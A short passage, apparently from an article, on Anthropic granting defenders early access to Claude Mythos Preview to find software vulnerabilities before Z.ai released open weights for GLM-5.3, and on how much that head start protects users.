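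Anthropic tried to use such an interval by giving trusted defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview five months before its report on GLM-5.3. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. How much this helped depends on how many of those flaws had been repaired before Z.ai published its weights, since users aren't protected until they install a fix.
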